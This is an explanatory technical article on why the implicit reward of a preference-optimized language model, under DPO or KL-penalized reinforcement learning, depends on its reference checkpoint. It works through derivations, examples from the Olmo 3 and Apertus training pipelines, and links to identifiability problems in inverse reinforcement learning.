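# Why implicit rewards in preference-optimized models depend on their reference checkpoint

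## What happens to a language model between pretraining and release?

Preference optimization comes late in a language model's training. Developers take pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Before this stage, the model has trained on trillions of words of text and imitated many example answers, so it already favours some answers over others for reasons unrelated to the pairs. To know what the pairs added, we therefore need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), from just before preference optimization began.

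### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software produces an answer by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

The same probabilities fix the probability of any complete answer, including one that somebody else wrote. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the answer is the word "Paris" followed by the end marker, two tokens in all. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and then, with "Paris" in place, gives the end marker 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. (The other half of the probability after "Paris" belongs to longer answers that begin with the same word.)

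Multiply a few hundred such numbers and the result is too small to handle comfortably, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the natural logarithms are −0.51 and −0.69, and their sum, −1.20, is the logarithm of 0.30. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over answers. No term in the sum is above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total, and a long answer will usually have a lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is. This is reason enough to be careful about treating raw log-probability as a measure of what a model prefers.

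### One model, stage by stage

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published how it made the models as well as the models themselves. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 complains that people treat language models as snapshots when each is the end of a long process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the technical account, also titled *Olmo 3*. The model discussed here is Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, the smaller chat model, with about seven billion weights.

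Olmo 3's first stage was pretraining, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe as training a network to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text. Olmo 3 predicts the next token. It trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 billion more to teach it to handle long documents. The resulting checkpoint is the base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Olmo 3's base model has had some training in answering, though, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the later pretraining data.

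Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came next. In this stage the model learns to imitate example answers, in this case answers to 2,152,112 prompts covering conversation, mathematics, code, safety and the use of software tools. Other language models wrote many of the examples. Where an older dataset contained answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the team substituted new ones from GPT-4.1, so some of what Olmo favours at this point it presumably took over from OpenAI's models. (The team started this stage from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo's reasoning model instead of the base model, one of several variations in the order of stages.)

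For preference training, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 259,922 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 team, defends that choice in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on, "despite its critics". The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to problems in mathematics, code and general chat. A program checks the answers that have a checkable result, another language model grades the chat, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

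| Stage | Training material | Checkpoint at the end | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 6 trillion tokens of text | Olmo-3-7B | – | – | – |
| SFT | example answers to 2,152,112 prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 65.1 | 21.8 | 16.5 |
| DPO | answer pairs for 259,922 prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | 79.6 | 43.3 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | the model's own answers, with scores | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 87.3 | 40.9 | 14.1 |

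The scores come from Ettinger and colleagues, and they changed between training stages in ways the last row alone doesn't show. Mathematics improved at every step. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, the score doubled during DPO and then fell slightly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score rose four points during DPO and fell more than six during reinforcement learning, leaving the finished model below its SFT checkpoint.

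Each stage starts from the model that an earlier stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller Ai2 model. SFT started from the endpoint of the pretraining stages, DPO from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model. The researchers also saved copies during training, including every 500 updates during DPO.

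A developer can keep, publish or delete a model's intermediate checkpoints, and which ones survive depends partly on luck and taste. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for the Instruct model from two DPO candidates, one with the best benchmark average and one that did better in informal testing, and then chose between the resulting models. According to Ai2's model card for the larger chat model, *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, a checkpointing fault meant that Ai2 could release only the last few checkpoints of the reinforcement learning run. Developers may also keep training a "final" model after its release. After the launch, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-weight reasoning model for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

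### Preference pairs and rewards

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody has a clearly defined loss function (a formula that training can minimize) for a good answer, so developers use preference data instead. They compare answers in pairs because it is much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark out of ten.

An answer can be labelled "preferred" without anyone having judged it better. For a large share of the Olmo pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, without comparing the two texts. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. At first, strong models supplied all of them, and the average score over nine benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 using the previous generation's data. The team then made sure that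 every set of candidates included answers from weak models and used the worst candidate as the rejected answer, which raised the average to 57.4. The contrast between the two answers seems to matter more than the quality of the preferred one.

Pairs can also contain an unintended preference. Larger models write longer answers, and in a fifth of the pairs built from the two Qwen models, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs also learns to be wordy. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, and accepted lower scores on some mathematics tests to get shorter answers.

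To turn pairs into something a model can learn from, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

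A's chance is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when A leads by one point, and 95 percent when it leads by three. Adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, because the formula contains only their difference. This kind of reward therefore has no natural zero. It can rank answers to the same prompt, but comparing answers to different prompts requires a further convention.

The older way to use this model is to build an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on the pairs so that its numbers make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula above, then use it to grade answers in reinforcement learning. Because an explicit reward model is a separate file, an outsider who has it can score any answer directly, without the language model it helped to train.

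### Why training stays close to its starting point

A reward model is an estimate, fitted to the kinds of answers that the pairs happened to contain. If training did nothing except push the reward up, the policy would sooner or later reach odd answers that score well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, the reference checkpoint, which is usually the one that training started from. The quantity to maximize, as Lambert sets it out, is

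average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference checkpoint and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, draw answers from the policy, take the log-probability of each under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference found unlikely. The number β (beta) sets the price of that movement.

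Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the reference gives each a probability of one half. With no penalty, the best policy always answers A. With beta at 0.5, it answers A 88 percent of the time, because going on to 99 percent would add 0.11 to the average reward but 0.15 to the penalty. With beta at 2, it answers A only 62 percent of the time. When there is a penalty, the finished model is therefore a compromise between the reward and the model it started from.

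DPO aims at the same compromise without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a loss that compares the policy's log-probabilities with those of the reference checkpoint. The reward is now implicit in the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and a short derivation shows why.

### What an outsider can compute

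How much of this anyone outside the developer can check depends first on the form in which the model is available.

A chat interface shows only text, but a user can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the model in the example were asked for the capital of France a thousand times, about 300 of the replies should be "Paris" alone. This method quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, would appear about once in five billion attempts. Chat services also tend to add their own instructions to the prompt, so the counts depend on the service as well as the model.

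Some programming interfaces return log-probabilities. OpenAI has an option that lists each output token with its log-probability and the top alternatives. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification for such interfaces, has the same option and describes its content as "sampled logprobs", meaning that the numbers belong to text the model has just produced. Adding them up gives the log-probability of that answer, but a preference pair consists of two texts fixed beforehand, and the model may never produce the rejected one. An interface that scored text supplied by the user would remove this obstacle. Log-probabilities can also be missing for text the model does produce. In a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got empty lists after requesting answers in a fixed format, and noted that log-probabilities were not available for the models'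 reasoning.

Downloading the weights removes all of these limits. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model on any prompt and answer, including both answers in a preference pair, and read the log-probability of every token as often as they like. They can also look inside the network while it runs. But they can do this only for the checkpoints they have, and for many models they have only one.

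Suppose someone downloads a finished model and scores two equally long answers, a polite refusal and a blunt one. The polite answer has a log-probability of −40 and the blunt one −55. Preference training may have produced the whole gap of 15. Or the SFT checkpoint may have had a gap of 20, from imitating polite examples, which preference training then narrowed. Both histories end in the same weights, so the final checkpoint alone can't show whether preference training widened or narrowed the gap.

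## Why does the implicit reward depend on the reference checkpoint?

The implicit reward of an answer is beta times its log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference checkpoint. Changing the reference therefore changes the reward, even if the trained model stays the same. The formula comes from solving the penalized objective for the best policy, then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy.

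### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt x, the penalized objective is a sum over every possible answer y:

Σ π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Now build a new distribution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so that high-reward answers gain weight, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

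The total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ), goes by the name of partition function. It depends on the prompt but not on any particular answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Put this expression into the objective in place of r. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

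The left-hand term does not depend on the policy. The divergence on the right is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, presents this derivation and credits the result to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

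The formula reproduces the two-answer example from the previous section, where the reference gave A and B a probability of one half each, their rewards were 1 and 0, and beta was 0.5. A's weight is 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and B's is 0.5. Dividing A's weight by the total of 4.19 gives A a probability of 88 percent.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same objective as a Bayesian update, in which the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. We can't infer the reward from the trained policy alone, just as we can't tell from a posterior of 50 percent whether the evidence supported a hypothesis or counted against it unless we know the prior.

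### From the policy back to the reward

The expression for the reward contains Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute for a real model. Fortunately the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. When both answers belong to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) )

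DPO puts the policy in training where π* stands and fits this difference to the recorded preferences. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. Developers fit an explicit reward model with the same loss, except that there a separate network supplies the two rewards.

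When training starts from the reference, the policy and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the current implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

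The loss uses only four numbers for each pair, two log-probabilities from the policy and two from the reference. The reference's log-probabilities never change during training, so a developer can compute them once beforehand and then train without the reference checkpoint. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use. An outsider who wants to score a new answer still needs the checkpoint, because the stored log-probabilities cover only the answers in the training data.

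The polite and blunt refusals had log-probabilities of −40 and −55 under the final model, and the formula gives a different result for each of their two possible histories. If the SFT checkpoint gave both refusals −50, the log-ratios are +10 and −5, and with beta at 0.1 the implicit reward is 1.5 points higher for the polite refusal. If the checkpoint gave them −38 and −58, the log-ratios are −2 and +3, and the implicit reward is 0.5 points higher for the blunt one.

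### When reinforcement learning did the training

A DPO model's implicit reward is, by construction, the reward that training has fitted so far. The loss contains no other reward, so this reward equals beta times the log-ratio at any point in the run. This holds even if the fit to the preference pairs is poor, or if the pairs are a poor record of what people want. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that in a related method that learns from rankings, the implicit reward changes as the policy changes, and the formula doesn't mean that training has maximized a fixed score.

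Reinforcement learning does have a separate reward, such as scores from a reward model or a checking program. Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the reweighted-reference formula comes from the objective, not from any particular algorithm. The formula therefore applies whichever algorithm is used, but it describes only the optimum. Before the first update of a reinforcement learning run, every log-ratio is zero, however widely the reward model's scores differ. If the run stops early, the log-ratios will usually be between zero and the values that would match those scores.

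Real training runs probably stop short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted the reward each method achieved against its divergence from the reference. DPO achieved a higher reward at a given divergence than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. If PPO had reached the optimum, no other method could have achieved a higher reward at the same divergence. The model was small and the task was easy, but there is no obvious reason to expect training to get closer to the optimum on harder problems.

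The log-ratio of such a model still has a meaning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for one particular reward, which is beta times its log-ratio against the model it came from. So the log-ratio is always a reward that would have produced the model, whether or not it is the one the developer used.

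Mitchell and colleagues also showed that the log-ratio carries usable information. They took the log-ratio between a small chat model and its base model and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. In the Llama 2 family, for instance, the small models had 7 billion weights and the large one had 70 billion. Averaged over three model families, this method closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models, as judged by GPT-4.

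When a model works as an agent, the log-ratio at the optimum no longer gives the reward, because tools and users add text that the model didn't choose. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it instead gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Suppose an agent sends the same query to an unreliable database on two occasions. The query works once and fails once, and the final answers earn rewards of 1 and 0. The query has the same log-ratio both times, because the difference between the outcomes was luck.

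Oh and colleagues extend their result to algorithms that clip each update instead of using an explicit penalty, and prove that clipping keeps the policy near the reference. However, the log-ratio matches the advantage only when the policy makes the best trade-off between reward and divergence, and a policy can stay near the reference without doing so.

### Three answers, two rankings

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the final model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The table compares the final model with two earlier checkpoints, the SFT model and the base model.

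| Answer | Final model | SFT checkpoint | Log-ratio against SFT | Base model | Log-ratio against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.182 | 0.20 | 0.916 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.916 |

The implicit reward ranks B first and A last when the reference is the SFT checkpoint, but A first and C last when it is the base model. With beta at 1, the rewards imply that B beats A in 64 percent of comparisons under the SFT reference, and that A beats B in 71 percent under the base reference.

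Each column of log-ratios is correct about the training it covers. SFT tripled A's probability, from 0.20 to 0.60, and preference training then brought it down to 0.50. Somebody who used the base model as the reference would conclude that preference training had taught the model to favour A, when it had done the reverse. (With several stages of training, the log-ratio splits into one part for each stage.)

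Without any earlier checkpoint, an outsider could use the reference-free score, which is the log-probability under the final model alone. Here it ranks the answers in the order A, B, C. This score still implies a choice of reference, because it gives the same ranking as a reference that assigns every answer the same probability, and no real language model starts out that way. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) prove a version of this for training in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that dropping the reference from the DPO loss is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely instead of for staying near a particular model.

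### Any reward fits the final model

The example might suggest that the final model at least narrows down the possible rewards. By itself it doesn't narrow them at all. Let π be any policy and r any reward whatever, and define a reference

ρ(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp( −r(x, y) / β ) / W(x)

where W(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that training started from ρ and used the reward r. The best policy is then ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ), rescaled to add up to one. The two exponentials cancel, and what is left is π. So for every reward there is a reference that makes the final model exactly optimal. (The proof needs finite rewards and a limit on the length of answers, so that W(x) is finite.)

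For the three answers, we can therefore choose the rewards first and then find a reference that matches them. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and beta is 1, the matching reference gives them probabilities of about 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. These rewards make C the best answer, although the final model is least likely to give it. Preference training would have multiplied C's probability by almost five and still left it in last place. If all three rewards are equal, the matching reference is the final model, and preference training changed nothing.

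A reference can reverse the implicit reward's ranking and still look like an ordinary language model, although many references built to order would be strange and nobody would train from one. For example, a reference with probabilities of about 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19 looks like a plausible model related to the final one. Against it, the implicit reward ranks A first, then C, then B, which reverses the ranking against the SFT checkpoint. For any model and reference, squaring the model's probabilities, dividing them by the reference's probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one gives a new reference that changes the sign of every reward difference.

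Testing the final model on more prompts doesn't help either, because the construction works separately for each prompt. Outside knowledge of the reference might help, for example knowing that it was an SFT checkpoint of a certain base model. That rules out many candidates, but only measurement can show how much error the remaining ones allow.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state the general fact behind all this. Under mild conditions, *any* pair of models defines a reward, and the second model is what training the first on that reward would produce. They write the penalty weight as 1/β, but in the convention used above the reward is

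r(x, y) = β log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is any constant that depends only on the prompt. Christian and colleagues apply this to models from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama family, neither of which came from training the other. A reward that would turn one into the other exists all the same. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that anyone trained a model on it. That evidence has to come from knowing which checkpoint the training started from and what the developer did next.

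### What the right reference settles

A DPO model and its correct reference checkpoint together determine the difference in fitted reward between any two answers to the same prompt, up to the scale factor beta. The same is true of the reward in a reinforcement learning run, provided that each answer has a fixed reward and the model has reached the optimum.

The constant for each prompt is still undetermined. It does not affect the preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not affect the optimal policy either. They also prove that every family of rewards that differ only by such constants contains exactly one that equals beta times a log-ratio, the one with Z(x) equal to 1. DPO therefore loses no generality by writing the reward as a log-ratio. Doing so picks one member of each family, and that choice does not reflect which prompts the developer cared about most.

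This rules out comparing log-ratios across prompts. For example, refusing might earn a reward of 1 and complying a reward of 0 on each of two prompts, with beta at 1. On the first prompt, the reference refuses 50 percent of the time, and training raises that to 73 percent, a log-ratio of 0.38. On the second, the reference refuses 1 percent of the time, and training raises that to 2.7 percent, a log-ratio of 0.98. The second log-ratio is more than twice as large, even though the reward for refusing is the same. Subtracting the log-ratio of complying from that of refusing gives 1 on both prompts, which is the difference in reward between the two responses.

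An implicit reward of zero means that the answer's probability did not change from the reference checkpoint, not that the answer is neutral in an absolute sense. Because probabilities add up to one, some answers must have negative implicit rewards whenever others have positive ones. An answer can therefore have a negative implicit reward even though the developer's reward for it was high, if other answers had higher rewards.

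Beta sets the scale of the implicit reward, and it can't be recovered from the checkpoints because doubling both the rewards and beta leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Beta doesn't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but it does affect any estimate of how strongly training favoured one answer over another. In the three-answer example, B's lead over A against the SFT checkpoint implies that B wins 64 percent of comparisons if beta is 1, but only 51.5 percent if beta is 0.1. Developers' choices vary enough for this to matter. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, while Liu and colleagues got their best chat scores from two 7-billion-weight models with 0.01 and 0.02.

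During DPO training, beta also controls how far the policy has to move from the reference. To fit a reward difference of one point, the gap between two responses' log-probabilities has to change by 10 if beta is 0.1, and by 100 if beta is 0.01. With a large beta, the policy can fit the preference pairs while still ranking responses by likelihood in much the same order as the reference.

Liu and colleagues found that with beta at 0.1, the implicit reward of one of their models ranked the better answer first in 72 percent of held-out pairs, while the policy's own probabilities did so in just under 50 percent. So a well-trained DPO model may still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, even though its implicit reward ranks them correctly. Lowering beta to 0.005 narrowed the gap, with figures of 77 and 70 percent, but that model's chat score fell from its best of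 16.3 to 12.4, and the other model degenerated.

### The same limit in inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring a reward from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, is an older problem than language models, and its answer is rarely unique. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes a "degeneracy" in which many different rewards make the same observed behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is the same for every action, any behaviour is optimal.

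The problem is easier if the agent chooses at random in a known way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* studies agents that earn a bonus of known size for spreading out their choices, which amounts to a known reference that gives every action equal probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour then fixes the reward except for one free number in each situation. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so n numbers remain free, one per situation.

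The same count applies to language models, with prompts as situations and complete answers as actions. The n free numbers are the constants for each prompt. If the reference is also unknown, it adds n × (k − 1) unknowns, as many as the equations the policy supplied. The policy then no longer constrains the reward, which agrees with the proof above.

Preference data could in principle determine more about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of data determine about a reward, given unlimited data. In its setting, people can compare any two complete courses of action, including ones with different starting points, and these comparisons determine the difference in total reward between them. For language models, the equivalent would be to ask whether an answer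 to one prompt is better than an answer to another. The preference pairs described so far compare answers to the same prompt, so they leave the constant for each prompt undetermined.

Skalse and colleagues also show that the sizes of reward differences come from how often labellers make mistakes. If people choose the worse answer 27 percent of the time, the gap is one point under the Bradley–Terry formula, but if they never choose it, we can learn little from the comparisons beyond the order. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues always took the preferred answer from the larger of two models. With labels that consistent, the size of the fitted gap probably depends a good deal on how long training lasted.

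The closest parallel to inferring an implicit reward without the reference is inferring a person's reward without knowing how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, somebody who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and be good at it. An unknown reference creates the same problem as an unknown planner, because a different reward can produce the same behaviour if the reference also changes to compensate.

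Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour fails to recover the true reward, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest explanations are degenerate, such as a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another explanation, which reverses both the reward and the planner, is about as simple as the true one. Similarly, the simplest account of any final model is that the reference checkpoint was identical to it and the reward was zero, which is wrong whenever preference training changed the model.

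Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer of people needs assumptions about rationality that no amount of observation can supply. The parallel with models is limited because the reference checkpoint is a file. If the developer kept it, releasing it would let observers use the actual checkpoint instead of assuming one.

Several groups have nevertheless applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a trained model's outputs as expert behaviour and tries to reconstruct the reward behind them. It lists non-identifiability among the weaknesses it found. *Learning from Failures* (2025) objects that such methods treat all preference pairs alike and so inherit this non-identifiability. It reports that giving special attention to failures yields sharper and more stable reconstructions. This may well help to choose among the candidate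 rewards, but the proof above still applies when the reference is unknown.

*IR³* (2026) trains a separate network to pick out an aligned model's answer from among several baseline model answers to the same prompt. The network's score estimates the log-ratio between the two models, up to a constant for each prompt. The method needs only text from both models, not their log-probabilities, but it still requires a baseline model.

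## Which checkpoint is the reference when training has several stages?

A model trained in several stages has several earlier checkpoints, and each gives a different log-ratio. To find out what one stage added, we have to compare the model at the end of that stage with the model at its start. The starting checkpoint is usually also the reference in the stage's loss, but developers sometimes pick another model, change the reference partway through, or use no reference.

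### Adding up the stages

When SFT and then preference training follow pretraining, the log-ratio from the base model to the final model is the sum of the log-ratios of the two stages:

log( π_final / π_base ) = log( π_SFT / π_base ) + log( π_final / π_SFT )

The SFT probabilities cancel on the right, so the equation holds for every answer and every training method, and it extends to any number of stages. For the three answers in the previous section, it gives these figures (A's total differs slightly because of rounding):

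| Answer | SFT | Preference training | Base to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.099 | −0.182 | 0.916 |
| B | −0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| C | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |

Someone with only the base and final models can compute only the last column. They might get the direction of A's change during preference training wrong. They might also conclude that preference training had no effect on B, when B's total is zero because SFT and preference training changed it by equal amounts in opposite directions. And they might attribute C's fall to preference training, though all of it happened during SFT.

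Implicit rewards don't add across stages as simply as log-ratios do, because each stage can have its own beta. Suppose an answer gains a log-ratio of 2 in a stage with a beta of 0.1 and another 2 in a stage with a beta of 0.5. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and 1, but we can't calculate them from the total log-ratio of 4 without knowing how much each stage contributed.

### Several rounds of DPO

The reference, the final checkpoint and beta are enough to compute the reward for a single DPO run with a fixed reference. Developers can also run DPO in rounds, with new preference pairs from the latest model each time, but they don't necessarily change the reference. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) takes each round's pairs from the previous round's policy, but the reference in its loss has no round number.

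The result depends heavily on whether the reference changes between rounds. In the earlier two-answer example, where A's reward was one point higher and beta was 0.5, one round at the optimum raises A's probability from 50 to 88 percent. If later rounds fit the same reward and keep the original reference, it stays at 88 percent. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, the odds of A grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, every round, so A's probability reaches 98.2 percent after two rounds and 99.8 percent after three.

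An outsider who compared the third model with the original reference, still using a beta of 0.5, would calculate a reward difference of three points instead of one. The first and last checkpoints give only the total over all rounds. To recover the reward for each round, the outsider would need the checkpoint from the end of every round.

### References that change during a run

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) update the reference within a single run to stop quality from falling as the policy moves away from its starting point. Late in a DPO run the loss has little curvature, and they suspect this makes it hard to reverse an earlier harmful change, such as a fall in the probability of the preferred answers. Resetting the reference restores the curvature.

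They tried two rules. The soft update averages the weights of the policy and the old reference at every training step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the AlpacaEval 2 scores, corrected for answer length, were 18.2 for ordinary DPO, 27.3 for the soft update and 27.7 for the hard update. But updating the reference too fast made results worse. When a smaller model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, the soft update beat ordinary DPO by 47 percent to 41 percent with α at 0.6, but lost by 19 percent to 75 percent with the faster updates at α = 0.8.

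A hard update resets every implicit reward to zero, its value at the start of a run. If a run ends 100 steps after the last update, the implicit reward against the current reference covers only those 100 steps. With the soft update and α at 0.6, the SFT checkpoint's share of the reference falls to about 0.01 percent within ten steps. Comparing the final model with the SFT checkpoint still shows what the whole run added, but an outsider needs the last reference to recover the reward in the loss at the end of the run.

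The training script may not make clear which checkpoint is the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to update the reference during training in TRL, an open-source training library. Its code passes a reference model to the trainer just as it would for a fixed reference, so the checkpoint named there may be only the first of many references.

### Merged checkpoints and multiple references

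Developers can also merge checkpoints by averaging their weights. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges models across rounds of DPO and warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference becomes unreliable.

We can compute a merged model's log-ratio against any earlier checkpoint, but the result is not a reward that anyone fitted. Averaging the log-probabilities of two DPO models with the same reference and beta would give the average of their implicit rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. Averaging their weights doesn't guarantee this, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. To recover the original rewards, an outsider needs both the models from before the merge and their references. If a later DPO run starts from the merged model, that model is usually the run's reference.

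Some losses use several references at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes one that computes the DPO loss separately against each reference and takes a weighted average. Each reference gives its own implicit reward, so an outsider needs all the references and their weights.

### Reinforcement learning before DPO

In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning came after DPO, so we have to compare the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint, not the final model, to isolate what DPO added.

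Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a group of Swiss research institutions, has the two stages in the opposite order. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then DPO. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, was trained with online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge model picks the best and worst. When the researchers tried this on the 70-billion-weight model, its answers became short and brittle, so they first trained it with offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs. The smaller model also had a short last stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), to bring its answers closer to a published charter of principles.

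| Stage | Model | Starting checkpoint | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | both | SFT | no KL penalty |
| Offline DPO | 70B | reinforcement learning | 25, divided by answer length |
| Online DPO | 8B | reinforcement learning | 0.1 |
| Online DPO | 70B | offline DPO | 0.1 |
| SDPO | 8B | online DPO | none |

Xu and colleagues give the starting checkpoints for their DPO runs but don't name the reference. (For SDPO, they do specify that the fixed "teacher" is the model that the stage started from.) If they followed the usual convention of using the starting checkpoint as the reference, the smaller model's reference was its reinforcement learning checkpoint. The larger model's reference would have been its reinforcement learning checkpoint for offline DPO and its offline DPO checkpoint for online DPO.

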